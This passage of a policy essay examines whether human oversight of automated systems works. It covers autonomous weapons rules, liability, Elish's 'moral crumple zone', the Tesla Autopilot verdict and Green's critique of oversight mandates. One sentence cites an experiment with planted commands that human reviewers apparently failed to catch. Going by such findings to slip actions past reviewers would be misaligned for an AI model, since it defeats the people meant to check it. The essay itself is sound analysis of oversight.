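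The more detailed requirements concern control exercised in advance. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. The military services must certify that operators have had suitable training. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs.

The directive comes closest to a time requirement in its definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon, which operators must be able to stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It reasonably bases the deadline for intervening on the amount of damage rather than on time. But it doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable, so a weapon might qualify even if its operators could never prevent its first mistake.

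Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" don't need this approval if they target only equipment, not people. The policy therefore requires less review by senior officials where operators have the least time. One argument for the exemption is that a missile is easier to define than a fighter and delay can be fatal. However, the Patriot battery that destroyed a British Tornado was defending itself against what looked like a missile.

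On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and take "corrective action" when necessary. An army could meet this definition by correcting its software after a bad strike. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

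The deadline passed in early September. The January 2023 version is still the latest that is easy to find in public, but the Pentagon could have revised it without publishing the new version. Congress should know whether it did, because the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress may also write its own rules. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to have a means of intervention, give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also create a register of failures and near misses and forbid the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear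 weapon. None of the provisions it describes sets a minimum time for a human decision.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security reports that, as of July, the talks had made modest progress but had not met their core goals, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The talks also proceed by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

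The year's scheduled expert sessions were over and there was still no treaty when Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, spoke to journalists in October 2026. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) quotes him asking, "Are we going to let machines target and kill human beings?" He warned that AI was shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it. A treaty that required human judgement but did not protect the time for it would not solve that problem.

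The table adds the rules on cars and trading for comparison.

| Rule | What the overseer must have | Minimum time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Understanding, and the power to override or stop | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority to change the decision | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgement, and training | None |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Alerts within 5 seconds, and a kill function | None |
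| UN Regulation 157 on lane-keeping cars | A request to take over | Normally 10 seconds |

The five seconds in the trading rules limit how late an alert may be and include no time for the recipient to think. Even the ten seconds in the last row are for taking the wheel, not for deliberating.

### Blame for the nearest human

When oversight fails, the overseer is easy to hold responsible for the harm because the log records her name. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the overseer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to the way the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

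One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Elish accepts that they made serious mistakes, but argues that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned the controls to them at the worst moment. EDPS quotes her view that people perform badly when they must "jump into an emergency situation at the last minute".

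She argues that automation has moved much control to designers and managers, while the public, investigators and courts still focus on the person at the controls. That person then receives more blame than their share of the control justifies. The Uber crash in Tempe fits this pattern, since prosecutors charged the operator and not the company.

A few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is, and it has exceptions. The man who failed to maintain a limousine's brakes went to prison, although he was nowhere near the crash. Some operators also deserve much of the blame they get. Uber's operator was watching a television show. The threat of punishment might persuade the next operator to put her phone away, but it can't enable anyone to read a 100-word request in two seconds. Elish's argument is strongest when the overseer did her best at a job nobody could have done.

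### When nobody is culpable

Other writers fear instead that nobody will be to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". The maker of a machine that learns can't always predict what it will do, and the user can't control it closely, so it seems unfair to hold either responsible. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

Speed makes it harder to hold anyone criminally responsible because serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes an ambulance for a military truck and fires. Its operator had one second to object and didn't realise what was happening. The commander who launched it intended a lawful attack on trucks, and the programmers finished their work two years earlier. Under the International Criminal Court's general rule, a war crime requires intent and knowledge, and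 none of them intended to attack an ambulance or knew that the weapon would. The voluntary act requirement may also make it harder to convict the operator, who made no movement.

This worry and Elish's can both be right about the same ambulance. The army might dismiss the operator, and newspapers might name her, while no court could convict anyone of a war crime. She would then take some of the blame that belongs to the people who gave her one second.

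Prior fault narrows the gap, because a commander who knew that the weapon often confused ambulances with trucks may have been reckless to launch it, just as Decina was reckless to drive. That could support a manslaughter charge in many national courts, though recklessness is generally not enough for the International Criminal Court. If the army tested the weapon thoroughly and limited where it could fire, but it failed in a way no one could have foreseen, the deaths may be a terrible accident in which nobody did anything wrong, and the lack of a culprit would not be a gap in the law.

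### Who else could answer for it

In war, commanders are the obvious people to hold responsible, because they can refuse to launch a weapon they don't understand. The main objection is that a commander's knowledge goes out of date. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones may start hunting for them one by one. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The doctrine of command responsibility also fits poorly, because it covers crimes that subordinates commit, and a drone can't commit a crime.

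Programmers and manufacturers know more about how a system fails. However, hundreds of people may have worked on it, none of them chose this target or this patient's file, and the customer may have used it in a way they advised against. Holding the manufacturer liable for a defective product is usually easier, because the victim doesn't have to prove what any programmer was thinking. New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software and are due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. A victim can get compensation under these rules, but that doesn't establish that anyone deserves blame.

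The strongest case is often against deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. They decide how many requests each overseer handles, how long she has for each one and whether the system waits for her answer. Uber halved the number of operators in its cars, and officers in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target when many of the strikes could have waited. One objection to blaming deployers is that they may understand little about the systems they buy, particularly if the vendor keeps updating them. A deployer could also shift its liability to overseers by making them sign a promise to read everything carefully. Courts should give such a promise little weight if the overseer never had time to keep it.

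States are responsible under international law for what their armed forces do, generally without proof that any individual meant to break the law. But victims rarely have a court in which to sue a foreign state, and a government can decline to admit responsibility. Five months after the missile strike on the school in Minab, the US government had not directly accepted blame. A state may also argue that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not break the law of war.

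### A verdict that divided the fault

A court can divide blame among several parties. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

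Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

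The jury accepted that an inattentive driver can be mostly at fault without excusing the company that relied on his attention. This answers part of Elish's worry. Manufacturers can foresee that drivers will look away and can design for this, for example with a camera that detects when a driver stops watching the road.

The jury's percentages divide responsibility for earlier choices. They don't measure control, since neither McGee nor Tesla's engineers were controlling the car in real time when it reached the junction. He couldn't see the road, and they weren't there. Because this was a civil case, the jury could also assign responsibility without finding that anyone intended the crash. A murder or war crimes trial can't convict a defendant of a percentage of an offence.

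### Does a duty to oversee do more harm than good?

The policy researcher Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and compared them with research on how people work with such systems. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies then lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

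IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates his concern. According to EDPS, its providers relied on doctors to catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it, and some of its recommendations were unsafe. Hospitals might have demanded better evidence before using it if nobody had been able to claim that doctors were checking it.

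Green would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would be a far better test than a minimum review time. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows that such evidence can be collected. A company whose reviewers did as badly as the testers in that experiment could hardly call their approval a safeguard.

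His proposal is harder to apply to systems already in use, or to weapons that an army wants to keep secret. A formal duty can still help even where overseers rarely stop anything. It can force an organisation to train them, as both the AI Act and Directive 3000.09 do. It can also produce records, such as the target-selection logs in the Senate draft. These logs would not give an operator more time, but investigators could use them to find out whether she had enough. Such records may protect her from becoming a crumple zone, because they show what was on her screen and for how long.

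A duty can also give an overseer the authority to refuse. A Polish adviser whose manager had prohibited overrides could have pointed to a rule like Article 14, which requires that she be able to make them. That authority would have helped less in Australia, where staff could already reject a debt notice but had targets that discouraged it. A regulator could check whether the authority was real by looking at how often overseers used it and what happened to them afterwards.
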